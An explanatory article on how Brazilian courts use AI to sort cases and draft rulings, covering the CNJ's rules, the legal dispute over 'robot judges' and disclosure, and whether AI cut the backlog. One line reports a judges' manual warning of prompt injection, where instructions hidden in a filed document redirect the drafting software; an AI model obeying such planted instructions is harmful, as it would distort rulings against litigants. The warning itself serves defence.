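# The debate over artificial intelligence in Brazilian court decisions

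## How Brazilian courts use AI and what the rules allow

Brazilian courts first used artificial intelligence to sort cases, and since 2024 they have increasingly used it to write text. Judges and their clerks, working in a system with tens of millions of pending cases, use it to summarise case files, search for precedents and draft rulings. Lawyers, judges and academics dispute whether a judge who signs an AI-drafted ruling has really decided the case, whether the parties have a right to know about AI's role in the decision, and whether AI makes the courts any faster.

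### Who writes a ruling, and who oversees the courts

Brazilian judges usually work from drafts prepared by clerks (*assessores*), a practice that long predates software able to write them. The clerks read the file and write the draft, and the judge corrects it, signs it and is responsible for it. The code of civil procedure requires a ruling to have a report (*relatório*) on the dispute and the course of the case, then the reasoning, then an operative part that grants or refuses the parties' requests. On appeal, one member of the panel prepares a draft with the help of clerks and submits it to the others for a vote.

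Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, describes how one judge's team began using AI. Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge, moved from a domestic violence court to a civil court in 2025. He says he took the post only because he was ready to work with AI, given the "absurd" volume and the repetition of the cases. He talked to colleagues, watched videos and built a workflow with his staff. He denies delegating blindly and says he keeps pressing the team to check everything. This is his own account of his chamber, and there is only his word for how thorough the checking is.

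The National Council of Justice (CNJ) is the administrative body that oversees Brazil's courts. It does not hear appeals or alter rulings, but it issues resolutions that bind the courts, including the rules on AI. The Supreme Federal Court (STF), which decides constitutional questions, held in 2005 that the council has no authority over it. The council's resolutions do bind the Superior Court of Justice (STJ), the highest court for other federal law. Lawyers have their own body, the Brazilian Bar Association (OAB), which they must join to practise.

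### From sorting appeals to drafting rulings

The early tools used predictive AI, which classifies, groups or forecasts. The STF began VICTOR in 2018 with the University of Brasília. An appeal reaches the STF only if it raises a constitutional question that matters beyond the parties, and the court keeps a numbered list of such questions. VICTOR converts the scanned pages of an appeal into text, finds where one document ends and the next begins, labels the main documents and matches the appeal to a question on the list. The STJ followed in 2019 with ATHOS, which groups appeals with similar wording so that the court can pick a few as test cases and apply the answer to the rest. *Inteligencia artificial en los tribunales brasileños*, by Siqueira, Cardin and Saldanha, takes 2019 as its starting point because the CNJ set up Inova PJe, an innovation laboratory for electronic case files, that year.

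Generative AI, which writes text in response to instructions, came into the chambers about five years later. The STF presented MARIA in December 2024, for drafting case reports and summaries of votes. The STJ launched Logos in early 2025. Logos takes the case file and, according to Bonin (2026) in *STJ vai treinar ministros do tribunal sobre uso de inteligência artificial*, produces a case report and a draft decision, which the chamber then edits. In November 2026 the STJ was preparing to train its ministers, as judges at the top courts are called, to use it. The state court of Rio de Janeiro has ASSIS, a drafting assistant for its judges. The labour courts share ChatJT, a chat tool for research, summaries and drafting, and the CNJ offers APOIA to courts across the country.

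*Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026) describes a manual that Rio's school for judges published in November 2026. The manual divides the work of a chamber into six stages and includes uses for AI in practically all of them. The software may summarise documents, set out each side's arguments, identify what is in dispute, link evidence to points, search for law and precedent, structure the reasoning, and help to write and revise the text. Interpreting the law, weighing the evidence and choosing the outcome stay with the judge. An appellate judge and a law professor wrote the manual, and they warn against letting a tool present one side's allegation as an established fact. They also warn of prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the software inside a document filed in the case.

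Queiroz sees a problem with this division of labour, because software that selects and orders the material can shape how the judge sees the facts even if it never proposes a result. In the Brazilian debate, automation bias means the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, and opacity means that the parties or the judge cannot see how a system reached its output.

### How many tools, in how many courts

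The latest national count, the CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* from late 2025, lists 157 projects in 43 courts. It covers state, federal and labour courts but not the STF and STJ, which have their own tools. Courts had 92 projects in regular use, 38 in testing, 23 in development and 3 at the planning stage, and Rio had dropped one to merge its function into ASSIS. Courts listed summarising as a task for 69 projects, classifying documents or cases for 59, and generating text such as draft orders and rulings for 56. They listed faster proceedings as an aim for 105 projects and better decisions for 51.

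Some of the published totals are inconsistent. The CNJ says in its summary that 157 projects, or 81.5%, began in 2024 and 2025, but its year-by-year table lists 61 and 67, which add up to 128. Since 128 is 81.5% of 157, the percentage is right and the count is wrong. The breakdown by type is harder to correct. The CNJ lists 82 generative projects, 57 predictive, 17 that combine the two and 13 of another kind, which add up to 169 rather than 157. Some projects must be counted twice, so the figures support only a rough estimate that about half are generative.

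Fifty-one courts answered a companion survey, the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), between 6 and 18 November 2025. Its table lists 43 courts with a project at some stage. Its conclusion gives 44, but 43 matches the mapping. Commercial models were the most common, with 24 courts naming Google's Gemini and 21 naming OpenAI's GPT.

The figure for AI use in general is higher. Cetic.br's *Órgãos públicos federais e estaduais, por uso de tecnologias de inteligência artificial*, a table from a survey of public bodies released in July 2026, reports that 94% of judicial bodies had used AI in the previous 12 months, against 55% in the executive branch. Camargo (2026), in *IA já está em 59% dos órgãos públicos*, gives 94% in the headline and 99% in the text. The 99% appears to come from the wrong chart. In Cetic.br's *TIC Governo 2025* (2026), it is the share of judicial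 bodies with a committee for information technology or data governance. The correct figure, 94%, counts institutions, so a court where a single department uses AI counts the same as a court where every chamber does. It does not measure how many rulings began as machine drafts.

### From Resolution 332 to Resolution 615

The CNJ issued its first AI rules, Resolution 332, in August 2020. It wrote them for software that helped courts manage cases, and according to Tribuna de Minas, they did not cover AI that drafts rulings. Under Article 23, courts were not to encourage the use of AI in criminal matters, especially models that suggest decisions. The CNJ exempted tools that calculate sentences or limitation periods, check for earlier convictions or sort files. However, a tool that checks for reoffending must not suggest a conclusion worse for the defendant than the one the judge would have reached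 without it.

Chatbots made these rules outdated. A September 2024 draft by the CNJ (2024) would only have amended Resolution 332, but after a three-day public hearing that month, the CNJ replaced the resolution with *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which took effect in July 2025. Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello, the councillor in charge of the new rules, promised that "no one will be judged by a robot", Tribuna de Minas reported. He was responding to the fear of what Brazilians call a robot judge (*juiz robô*), a system that decides cases itself instead of assisting a judge.

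Resolution 615 sorts AI systems by how courts use them. Each court assesses its own tools, and a national committee can change the result.

| Risk class | Example | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Predicting from a person's traits or behaviour whether they will reoffend, as grounds for a ruling | Ban |
| High | Weighing the evidence in a contested case | Regular audits, continuous monitoring and an impact assessment with public conclusions |
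| Low | Summarising documents under human supervision | Periodic review |

The CNJ no longer generally discourages the use of AI in criminal cases. It instead bans crime prediction based on personal traits and classifies as high-risk any tool that interprets facts as crimes, except for routine work in carrying out sentences. Within those limits, criminal judges may use AI much as civil judges do.

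Using AI for drafting can be low-risk or high-risk. Producing text to help with a ruling is low-risk if the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions, especially on the merits. Using AI to reach a conclusion on how a legal rule applies to the facts of a case is high-risk. For example, the use is low-risk if a judge tells the software to reject a claim because the time limit has passed and to write up the reasons, but high-risk if the judge gives it the file and asks who should win, even though the two drafts may look exactly alike.

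The difference matters in practice because the CNJ forbids private or outside generative AI for high-risk tasks, and most courts build on commercial models. In the CNJ mapping, courts rated 108 of their 157 projects low-risk and only 6 high-risk. They had not yet assessed 40, did not know the rating of 2, and placed one in a "medium" class that does not exist in Resolution 615. Every AI system must appear in Sinapses, the CNJ's catalogue of court AI, but the courts did not intend to register 21 of the projects.

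### Choosing a tool, training and disclosure

Judges and clerks may use generative AI that is available on the internet, preferably through access that their court provides and monitors. If the court offers no system tailored to judicial work, they may take out a private subscription, under conditions that the CNJ sets out in Article 19:

- They must complete training in the limits, risks and proper use of such tools.
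- The tool may only support the decision. The judge must check and revise its output and remains fully responsible for the ruling.
- The supplier may not train its models on the data, or use them for any other purpose without express authorisation.
- Sealed or confidential material must stay out, unless the user has made it anonymous beforehand or effective technical safeguards protect it.
- High-risk and excessive-risk tasks are off limits.

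The judge must also tell the court about the subscription, and a manager must report subscriptions used by staff. Courts that buy a system must train users before they start using it.

In November 2025, court practice lagged behind the rules. Of the 51 courts in the CNJ survey, 28 had institutional licences, while 12 relied on personal accounts, half of them free. In 23 courts, judges and staff had no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI.

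A judge who drafts with generative AI may choose whether to mention it in the ruling, but the court's internal system must log the use automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. Courts must also give the public general notices about AI in their services, but these do not tell litigants whether AI helped write the ruling in their case. One of the main legal disputes is whether judges should have to disclose AI use in the ruling itself.

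The log is therefore the only record of AI use that the rules guarantee, and many courts did not yet keep one. In the CNJ survey, 16 courts (31.4%) automatically logged AI use in rulings, 13 had no specific record and 4 were building one. The remaining 18 said the question did not apply because their AI was not generative. Among the courts to which it did apply, about half had a working log four months after the duty took effect. Courts without one were not necessarily in breach, since the CNJ had given courts twelve months from publication to adapt existing projects.

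### The national AI committee and the 2026 amendment

Resolution 615 also created a National Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Judiciary. It can reclassify a tool, order an audit, restrict commercial products and revise the list of risks. If it finds a breach, it can set a deadline for correction or report the matter to the competent authority, but it has no disciplinary powers.

The Brazilian Bar Association (OAB) has two representatives on the committee, who may speak but not vote. Prosecutors, public defenders and civil society are represented on the same terms. The voting members are drawn from the councillors and staff of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), judges from the various branches of the judiciary, judges' associations and judges' training schools. The OAB's two representatives are probably one full member and one alternate, because the original total of 14 full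 members adds up only if they are counted that way.

The March 2026 amendment, the CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026), or Resolution 674, concerns only the make-up of this committee. The CNJ now sends three councillors instead of two. At least one must sit on its technology commission, as before, and another must be the councillor in charge of personal data. The committee no longer has a fixed number of members. Resolution 674 did not change the risk classes, the conditions for private tools or the optional mention, although commentators discussing disclosure often cite Resolution 615 "as amended by Resolution 674", which can suggest that the CNJ revisited disclosure in 2026.

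A month later, the CNJ's *Portaria Presidência Nº 166 de 23 de abril de 2026* (2026) set internal rules for the committee that give the OAB somewhat more than the right to speak. The committee's president may summarily dismiss an inadmissible request from most petitioners, but one from the OAB must go before the full committee. A member without a vote, such as the OAB's, may also serve as rapporteur and write the proposal on which the others decide.

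## Legal arguments over who decides and what parties must be told

No Brazilian court openly lets software decide cases alone. Lawyers still argue about the robot judge because the constitutional guarantees that would forbid one may also limit how much a human judge can rely on software. EMERJ, Rio's school for judges, ran a 40-hour course in late 2024 that covered both customising ChatGPT and the "legal impossibility of the robot judge" (EMERJ, 2024).

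### The case against a robot judge

Souza e Silva Júnior (2025), in *A impossibilidade jurídica do juiz robô*, accepts that software could write a complete ruling and that courts will inevitably use AI, but argues that Brazilian law does not permit a ruling in which no human takes part.

One argument relies on the guarantee of a natural judge, which lawyers derive from two clauses of Article 5 of the Constitution. Clause XXXVII bans courts created for a particular case, and clause LIII allows only the competent authority to try or sentence anyone. Software has never held judicial office, which an authority must hold to be competent.

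This guarantee implies that judges may not delegate their power to decide. Article 93, clause XIV, lets court staff carry out administrative acts and routine orders, but only those that involve no decision. Some scholars of procedure would let a case move to whichever court can handle it best. Souza e Silva Júnior argues that this idea does not extend to software, because such transfers take place between bodies that already have judicial power.

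Article 5, clause LV, of the Constitution guarantees an adversarial hearing, which Brazilian lawyers understand as a right to influence the decision, not merely to be heard. Souza e Silva Júnior doubts that parties could exercise this right before a machine. He does not explain why an argument that changes the software's output has not influenced the decision, so this premise is weak without the next one.

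The duty to give reasons comes from Article 93, clause IX, which makes an unreasoned decision void. Software can produce text in the form of reasons, so the clause alone would not rule out decisions made by software. Souza e Silva Júnior therefore adds a theory of responsibility from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Judges may make only those decisions that they can justify by principles they would also apply in other cases, and they must answer for them personally. A machine cannot take on this responsibility, and the programmer and the software company cannot take it on in the machine's place because neither holds judicial office. The parties may agree to toss a coin or go to arbitration, but their consent does not turn the result into a court judgment.

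His last premise is equality. Proposals for robot judges usually start with small or simple claims. He argues that this would create second-class citizens, because a small sum can matter a great deal to the person claiming it. Supporters often cite Estonia, where software is supposed to decide claims below €7,000. Souza e Silva Júnior reports that a Brazilian colleague who did doctoral research there could not confirm that any court works this way.

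### How far the permissive side goes

Ferro (2020), in *Permissibilidade do juiz robô no ordenamento jurídico brasileiro*, finds that the rules on entering the profession prevent software from serving as a judge. The dictionary definition of a judge that Ferro cites mentions state authority but not being human. However, a candidate needs a law degree and three years of legal practice, and must pass a public examination and undergo a check of physical and mental health. Software is also excluded from arbitration and mediation, because arbitrators and mediators must be "capable" persons. The only possible role Ferro finds is that of conciliator in the small claims courts, who helps the parties settle and for whom a law degree is preferred but not required. Ferro thinks software is unsuitable even for that role, and a judge would still have to approve the settlement.

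Legislators could rewrite entry rules, some by constitutional amendment. Souza e Silva Júnior doubts that even an amendment could make a robot judge lawful. The two authors agree on the present law but disagree on whether it could change.

Andrade and Girão (2024), in *Justiça 4.0*, defend a "digital judge" for simple civil matters in the state of Ceará, on four conditions. The system must take in data in a standard form and be open to audit. It must handle only cases in which the law leaves little room for judgement. The parties must agree to its use after a clear explanation, and a human judge must be available to review its decisions.

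Andrade and Girão give modest examples. Small claims courts cannot hear most claims above 40 times the minimum wage, so software could compare the amount with the limit and decline the case. It could also tell a claimant who needs a lawyer to find one, or notify the other side of an internal appeal, as the relevant judge must always do. Some of these steps are close to the routine orders that staff may already issue. Other examples are real decisions, such as refusing to waive court fees, which could keep a poor litigant out of court. None of the examples has software settle a contested claim by itself, and Andrade and Girão test none of them. The study therefore supports automating routine orders better than it supports its broader claim that AI can judge simple cases.

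Andrade and Girão's answer on due process matters more for the wider debate. Parties cannot observe a human judge's thinking, so they can only check whether the written reasons respond to each relevant argument, as the code of civil procedure requires, and appeal if they do not. Andrade and Girão conclude that due process depends on the reasons in the ruling and not on the internal process that produced it. If they are right about a robot judge, the same argument supports even more easily the use of an AI draft signed by a human judge.

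### Which objections reach an AI draft

Several of the objections apply only to full automation. If a human judge signs the ruling, it has been issued by someone who holds judicial office and can answer for it, and small claimants have the same kind of judge as everyone else. Souza e Silva Júnior acknowledges that supporters of AI can argue on this ground that nothing has been delegated.

Maciel, Tawfeiq and Sene (2024), in *Jurisdição em algoritmos*, think the principles of the natural judge and non-delegation apply more broadly. They conclude that systems that suggest draft rulings are unconstitutional even if a judge reviews and signs the text, and they want courts to recognise a right to a "natural (and human)" judge. They point to Resolution 332's warning about criminal cases, which the CNJ has since dropped, and argue that the CNJ would have had no reason to worry if a suggested decision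 were only support.

The usual reply is that clerks have always written drafts. Maciel and colleagues cite the procedural scholar Assis, who finds that practice delicate but acceptable as long as the judge reads, corrects and signs the draft. They accept that no judge could write every ruling alone, but they worry that judges will not review every machine draft, especially while their superiors assess them mainly by output.

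That worry is reasonable, but it concerns the judge's conduct, not who or what wrote the draft. By the same standard, a judge who signs a clerk's draft unread acts unconstitutionally, while one who works through a machine's draft does not. Ferro makes a similar point, that a court can in effect have a robot judge without calling it one if a human merely endorses what the machine has decided. The comparison with clerks is limited, because a clerk's mistake affects only the cases that clerk handles, while a fault in a shared system can recur in many chambers at once.

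### Where deciding begins

A repetitive consumer claim shows how hard the line is to draw. Suppose a customer sues a bank over a monthly insurance charge. The bank files a signed contract, and the customer replies that the signature is not hers. The court has hundreds of similar claims against the same bank, and the judge's team uses AI at each stage. The CNJ classifies uses of AI rather than stages of a case, so the table applies the CNJ's categories to this example.

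| Step | What the software does | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Condenses the claim, the defence and the documents | Low, under human supervision |
| List of issues | Sets out what the parties dispute | Low if it only organises their arguments; high if it assesses whether the signature is genuine |
| Precedent search | Finds rulings on similar charges | Low if it only finds them; high if it concludes that one of them settles this claim |
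| Draft | Writes the report and the reasons | Low if the judge has chosen the outcome and gives the instructions; high if the software works out who should win |
| Signature | Nothing; the judge adopts the text | None, because the classes apply only to AI |

Suppose the summary mentions the signed contract but leaves out the customer's denial that she signed it. The list of issues then includes whether the charge matches the contract, but not whether the signature is hers. The search returns rulings that uphold signed contracts. The judge reads this material, decides for the bank and tells the software to write up the reasons. Every step is low-risk and the judge chooses the outcome, yet the customer loses because the summary omitted her denial.

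Barboza and Buss (2026), in *Quem decide o que o juiz vê?* ("Who decides what the judge sees?"), argue that decisive stages of judging still escape control under the CNJ's rules. The manual from Rio's school for judges places the boundary between support and decision later, at the choice of outcome. Its motto, which Queiroz quotes, is "AI supports. The judge decides." To limit the influence of the selection of what the judge sees, the manual tells chambers to keep the sources, mark contradictory information and check in the original whether each precedent supports the point. In the bank case, a judge who compared the summary with the customer's reply would catch the omission. But the manual is only guidance, and Queiroz notes that it does not show how courts would verify compliance.

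Neither test is enough by itself. If selecting material counted as deciding, then clerks, who have long prepared files, would be deciding cases too. A judge who had read nothing but a misleading summary would still have decided properly if only the choice of outcome counted. A more useful test is whether the judge knows the file well enough, apart from what the software supplied, to notice that a draft is wrong and reject it. Colombia's Constitutional Court took a broadly similar approach to a judge who had consulted ChatGPT. Moreira Junior writes in *Transparência qualificada e uso ético da inteligência artificial no Judiciário* that the court allowed AI as an aid because the AI had not replaced the judge, who must still interpret the facts, weigh the evidence and decide.

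### Opacity and the right to human review

Because AI systems can be opaque, the duty to give reasons applies to AI drafts as well as to robot judges. Maciel and colleagues argue that if nobody can see how a system reached its proposal, a party cannot tell whether its arguments influenced it. Challenging the system may also require an expert, whom a poor litigant cannot afford.

Andrade and Girão would answer that the party needs only the written reasons, and for many errors that is a good answer. The bank's customer can see that the ruling ignores her denial and file a motion for clarification, which exists partly to correct omissions. But an audit might reveal problems she cannot see by reading one ruling, such as which precedents the search left out or whether the same tool has tilted hundreds of similar cases towards the bank.

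The CNJ's rules offer limited help. Resolution 332 called for a satisfactory explanation, which a human could audit, of any decision a model proposed, but Resolution 615 requires explanations only where they are technically feasible. This exception could cover much of the drafting software now in use, since nobody can fully trace how a large language model produces a particular text.

Article 20 of the data protection law gives people a right to request review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. A ruling that a judge has reviewed and signed is not solely automated, so the article does not cover ordinary AI drafting. It also does not require the reviewer to be human. The 2018 text required review "by a natural person", but the government removed those words through a provisional measure that December. Congress passed a paragraph restoring human review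 in 2019, but the president vetoed it.

A commission of jurists prepared the draft behind Bill 2338/2023, the general AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024 and sent to the Chamber of Deputies. The draft listed rights to prior information, to an explanation, to challenge AI decisions and to human participation in them. It made human participation depend on the context and the state of the technology. Souza e Silva Júnior objects that this leaves unclear how much humans would participate, and that people may gradually stop intervening as they come to trust the system. He also thinks that explaining or contesting a decision afterwards is no substitute for taking part in making it.

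### Whether the ruling should mention AI

Isabella Ferrari, a federal judge in Rio de Janeiro, defends the CNJ's compromise, under which judges may choose whether to mention AI use in a ruling but the use must be logged. She points out in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI* that judges need not reveal whether they discussed a case with colleagues or which secondary sources they read. Requiring them to mention AI might suggest that AI-assisted rulings are different and less legitimate. The log still lets the court supervise and study the practice.

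Ferrari does not disclose her own use of AI, which she describes as checking grammar, restructuring text and occasionally brainstorming. Her comparison with talking to colleagues fits those uses well, but it fits less well when a tool has summarised the file and drafted the reasons. She also says she stays silent because neither her court nor the wider judiciary has a consistent practice, and isolated disclosures could give litigants uneven expectations. That is a good argument for a common rule, but requiring every judge to disclose would solve the problem just as well.

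Moreira Junior, a lawyer, defends what he calls qualified transparency, under which the court keeps the log and parties or others with a legitimate interest may consult it. He classifies AI use as a preparatory administrative act, like obtaining a technical opinion, and not as part of the ruling. Under this classification, the duty of publicity applies in full only to the ruling and its reasons. In his view, a party has no more need to know about AI use than about a spellchecker, unless the decision has a concrete defect.

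This position has three problems. Moreira Junior attributes the right of access to Article 19 of Resolution 615, but the article provides for the log only as an internal control, so a court could refuse a party's request. His comparison with preparatory documents also supports more openness than he wants, because the freedom of information law gives access to such documents once the authority has made its decision. He warns that automatic publicity would discourage responsible use of AI, but his main evidence is a survey of 319 knowledge workers about critical thinking and generative AI, not a study of judges who had to disclose their use of it.

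Judge Madeira Dezem calls instead for compulsory mention of AI use. The CNJ gives that view some support in the preamble to Resolution 615, which states that using generative AI to help produce rulings "requires transparency". Maciel and colleagues read the earlier Resolution 332 as requiring courts to tell litigants in some way when AI contributed to a decision about them. Even Andrade and Girão, who would give AI the largest role, insist that the parties know beforehand and agree.

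The content of a notice matters as much as whether it is compulsory. A standard line saying the judge used AI would cover both a grammar check and a full draft, so the bank's customer would learn very little from it. A notice listing the tasks AI performed would be more useful, because she would know whether to check the summary, the precedents or both. Parties could get the same information from a detailed enough log if they had a clear right to see it after the ruling.

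Commentators also disagree about who should settle the question. Moreira Junior treats the CNJ as a regulator of the justice system and AI use as a matter of court administration. Maciel and colleagues question whether the council has this power, because the Constitution gives it control over the courts' administration and finances, and they consider AI support for rulings part of judging. Both views depend on where deciding begins. If drafting is part of the decision, the case for disclosure is stronger, and the CNJ has a weaker claim to the authority to make it optional. Brochado and Soares (2026), in *A transparência no uso de IA generativa pelo Judiciário*, also connect transparency with impact assessment and the limits of judicial self-regulation.

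### The bar and the petition to ban ChatGPT

The bar's documents do not form a single position on AI in rulings. The Conselho Federal da OAB's *Recomendação n. 001/2024* (2024), from the OAB's national council, gives guidelines for generative AI in legal practice, which is a separate subject from what judges may do with it. OAB/RJ's *Cartilha para o uso ético da IA na prática jurídica*, a booklet by a working group of the Rio section, is closer to the question of rulings. It warns that technology becomes an obstacle to justice when an algorithm invents case law or automated bias decides a litigant's fate. The group adds that it does not want to halt the technology, and its warning is not a demand for a ban or compulsory disclosure.

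Ana Amelia Menna Barreto argues in *Magistrado é obrigado a informar o uso de IA na decisão?* that judges need not disclose AI use. She chairs the AI commission of the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers and belongs to the OAB Federal Council's AI commission, but writes under her own name. She adds that a judge faces no sanction even if no human reviews the AI's output, and that a prompt left in a ruling by accident brings only embarrassment. She is right about disclosure but overstates how safe judges are from sanctions. The judge remains responsible for the ruling, and the national AI committee can report a breach to authorities with disciplinary powers.

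The most direct attempt to stop judges from using generative AI came in early 2023, before the CNJ had any rules on it. A petitioner asked the CNJ to ban judges from using ChatGPT to decide cases or write reasons, while still allowing recreational use (*Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000*, 2024). The petitioner relied on the natural judge guarantee and argued that judges could not transfer their duty to decide to a program made by OpenAI.

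The rapporteur refused an urgent order in February 2023, and the council unanimously rejected the petition on 21 June 2024. It found that the petitioner had identified no specific administrative act to review and had not shown that any Brazilian court used ChatGPT. It also noted that a working group was already studying rules for generative AI. The council stressed that judges must keep the power to review and control what the tools produce, but it did not rule on whether an AI draft violates the natural judge guarantee. Its technology committee had acknowledged that the guarantee must be rethought because of language models. The OAB did not vote because its seats on the council were vacant.

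## Whether AI has reduced the backlog

Brazil's backlog fell by 11% in two years, while drafting tools were spreading through the courts. But most of the fall probably came from a campaign to close old tax-collection suits.

### The case for efficiency and the latest figures

Ferrari, the federal judge who defends the CNJ's disclosure rules, describes a court system with 80 million pending cases, a settlement rate below 8%, and judges who each issue an average of nine decisions per working day. She argues that courts cannot wait for perfect solutions as they look for tools, but she leaves open whether AI can deliver justice on this scale.

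Her figure for the backlog is now out of date. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) puts the national backlog at 75.0 million cases at the start of 2026. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, reports about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, up from the 39.4 million that the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025) reports for 2024.

A simple sum links these numbers:

pending at year end = pending at the start + new cases + reopened cases − closed cases

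The last column of the table uses it to work out net closures, meaning closed cases minus reopened ones.

| Year | Pending at year end | New cases | Net closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 84.4 million | 36.9 million | – |
| 2024 | 79.1 million | 39.4 million | 44.7 million |
| 2025 | 75.0 million | 40.7 million | 44.7 million |

On these figures, net closures did not rise in 2025, the year the STJ launched Logos and the labour courts launched ChatJT. The backlog fell by less than in 2024 because more new cases arrived. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different publications. The CNJ first put the end-of-2024 backlog at 80.6 million cases and later at 79.1 million, presumably after courts corrected their records.

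Nogueira (2026), in *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025*, nevertheless calls 2025 a record year for productivity. That may be right, because a decided case can stay open if the losing side appeals or the winner has to enforce the ruling.

The CNJ's Goal 1 is for courts to decide more cases than they receive. In 2025 they received 29.9 million cases under this goal and decided 30.8 million, according to the CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). That surplus of about 0.9 million is much smaller than the 4.0 million fall in the backlog. The two numbers need not match, because the goal covers only part of the caseload, but the gap suggests that much of the fall came from closing files outside Goal 1.

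Estimates of the change in the STJ's backlog vary widely with the measure used. Oliveira, Souza and Pimenta (2026) report that the court received 508,523 cases in 2025 and judged 781,788. If every judgment had ended a case, the backlog would have dropped by about 273,000. Under Goal 1, however, the STJ resolved only about 24,000 more cases than it received. The 781,788 judgments probably include several decisions in the same case, such as a ruling and a later one on an internal appeal against it.

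### What a cut of one tenth would take

To cut the current backlog by a tenth (7.5 million cases) in a year, courts would need 48.2 million net closures if new cases stayed at 40.7 million. That is 3.5 million (about 8%) more than in 2025, or roughly 200 extra cases for each judge.

If new cases grew by another 1.3 million, as they did in 2025, the courts would have to close 4.8 million extra cases, an increase of about 11%. A modest gain in output could therefore reduce the backlog noticeably, but a modest rise in lawsuits could cancel much of that effect.

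### Other explanations for the fall

The reported 75% rise in closed cases between 2020 and 2024, which supporters of AI can cite, is weak evidence that AI has reduced the backlog. 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, which makes it a poor baseline. The timing also doesn't fit drafting tools. The CNJ reports that closures rose by 19.9% in 2024, which puts the 2023 total at about 37.4 million. If the 75% figure is right, about three fifths of the rise had happened by the end of 2023, before the STF and STJ presented their drafting tools.

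The closure of tax-collection suits is a stronger explanation for the smaller backlog than AI. Governments sue to recover unpaid taxes, and many of these suits stall because the court cannot find the debtor or anything to seize. In February 2024, the CNJ told judges to end suits for less than R$10,000 that had gone a year without useful progress, if the court had not served the debtor or had found no assets. According to the judiciary's *Relatório de Gestão* (2025), courts ended about 13 million tax-collection suits between October 2023 and July 2025, and the number pending fell from 26.9 million to 17.8 million.

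That fall of 9.1 million almost equals the 9.4 million drop in the whole national backlog between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, though the periods differ by a few months, so the comparison is approximate. Software may also have helped courts find suits that met the criteria. Even so, a rule change gave judges a reason to close these cases, and they did not need generative AI to do so.

The tax suits also distort figures on speed. At the end of 2024, pending tax-collection cases were on average six years and nine months old, compared with two years and eleven months for other cases. Closing old tax suits lowers the average age of all pending cases even if other cases move no faster.

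Spending may also be a factor. Jornal de Brasília's *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões* (2026) reports that court spending reached a record R$164 billion in 2025, about 12% above the CNJ's figure of R$146.5 billion for 2024, before adjusting for inflation. Since net closures were flat, the cost per closed case rose.

The STF is outside the national totals, but its supporters also credit AI with reducing its backlog. Reports in June 2025 put the backlog at its lowest level since 1992, and the court's AI team gave its tools part of the credit. *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas* (Mac Cord, 2026) reports that the court had 21,062 cases at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 150,001 in 2006. However, the backlog had already fallen to 45,245 by 2017, the year before the STF began VICTOR, its first AI tool. About 81% of the decline therefore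 came before VICTOR.

Flávio Dino, a justice of the STF, credits the fall in the backlog to a constitutional amendment and a 2006 law that let the court refuse appeals that lack wider importance. VICTOR helps staff apply that filter, so it may have contributed to the later part of the fall. Dino opposes the mass use of AI in the courts, even under human supervision, because he thinks it contradicts the constitutional idea of limited power.

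### Evidence from individual courts and tools

National totals do not show what the backlog would have been without AI. If some courts adopted a tool earlier than others, comparing them could help estimate its effect, but the available figures mostly describe use or overall output.

Ferrari reports that ChatJT had more than 26,000 users and one million conversations by November 2025. Users had built nearly 17,000 custom assistants and shared 429 of them. These numbers show wide interest, but users had averaged only about one conversation a week since the launch in March. The numbers do not measure whether anyone finished a case sooner.

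The labour courts' results do not clearly show that AI has reduced their backlog. Under Goal 1, regional labour courts and their trial courts received 3.43 million cases in 2025 and decided 3.35 million. The federal courts decided 9% more than they received. In *Justiça do Trabalho julga mais ações do que recebe*, Nogueira (2026) reports that by December 2026 the labour courts were deciding more cases than they received, but their backlog was still high. He also reports progress with settlements and precedents at the Superior Labour Court, either of which could reduce the caseload without AI.

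Rio's state court, which has ASSIS, looks more successful. It closed about 123 cases for every 100 new ones in the first half of 2026, according to *Justiça do Rio julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos* (Corrêa, 2026). The court's monthly bulletin, *TJERJ em Números* (TJRJ, 2026), put its backlog at 5.39 million cases in February. The court's published figures for June add up to 5.25 million, a fall of 2.5% in four months.

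Pending appeals in the second instance fell by 29%, while the backlog in the small claims courts rose by 3%. Small claims courts handle many repetitive consumer disputes, which seem well suited to AI drafting, so if ASSIS had sped up work generally, it should have helped there too. Without figures on which chambers used ASSIS, nobody can tell whether it explains the fall in pending appeals.

*Desembargador implanta solução de IA que agiliza processos no TJAM* (Graça, 2026) describes José-40, a tool built by the staff of appellate judge Cézar Luiz Bandiera in Amazonas. His chamber had almost 4,000 pending cases when the team took over, and the team credits the tool with making proceedings significantly faster after a year of use. But the team is assessing a tool it built itself, and a new team might have cut the backlog anyway by reorganising its work.

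Another reason staff impressions are weaker evidence than measured output is that a clerk easily notices that a draft took ten minutes instead of an hour, but may overlook the time the judge then spends correcting it. The case may also wait just as long for a signature or a hearing. Measured output avoids this problem but can reward haste. One judge came under investigation after issuing 969 decisions in a month. A useful study would compare similar chambers with and without the tool, and count appeals and reversals as well as closed cases.

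Researchers in Pakistan came closer to such a test. *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) describes how some judges received training in JudgeGPT, an AI tool for courts, while others received generic training or none. The judges trained in JudgeGPT resolved 6.3% more cases. They logged in 56 times and sent 212 prompts on average, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges who received generic training. Judges with no training tended to stop using the tool after about a month.

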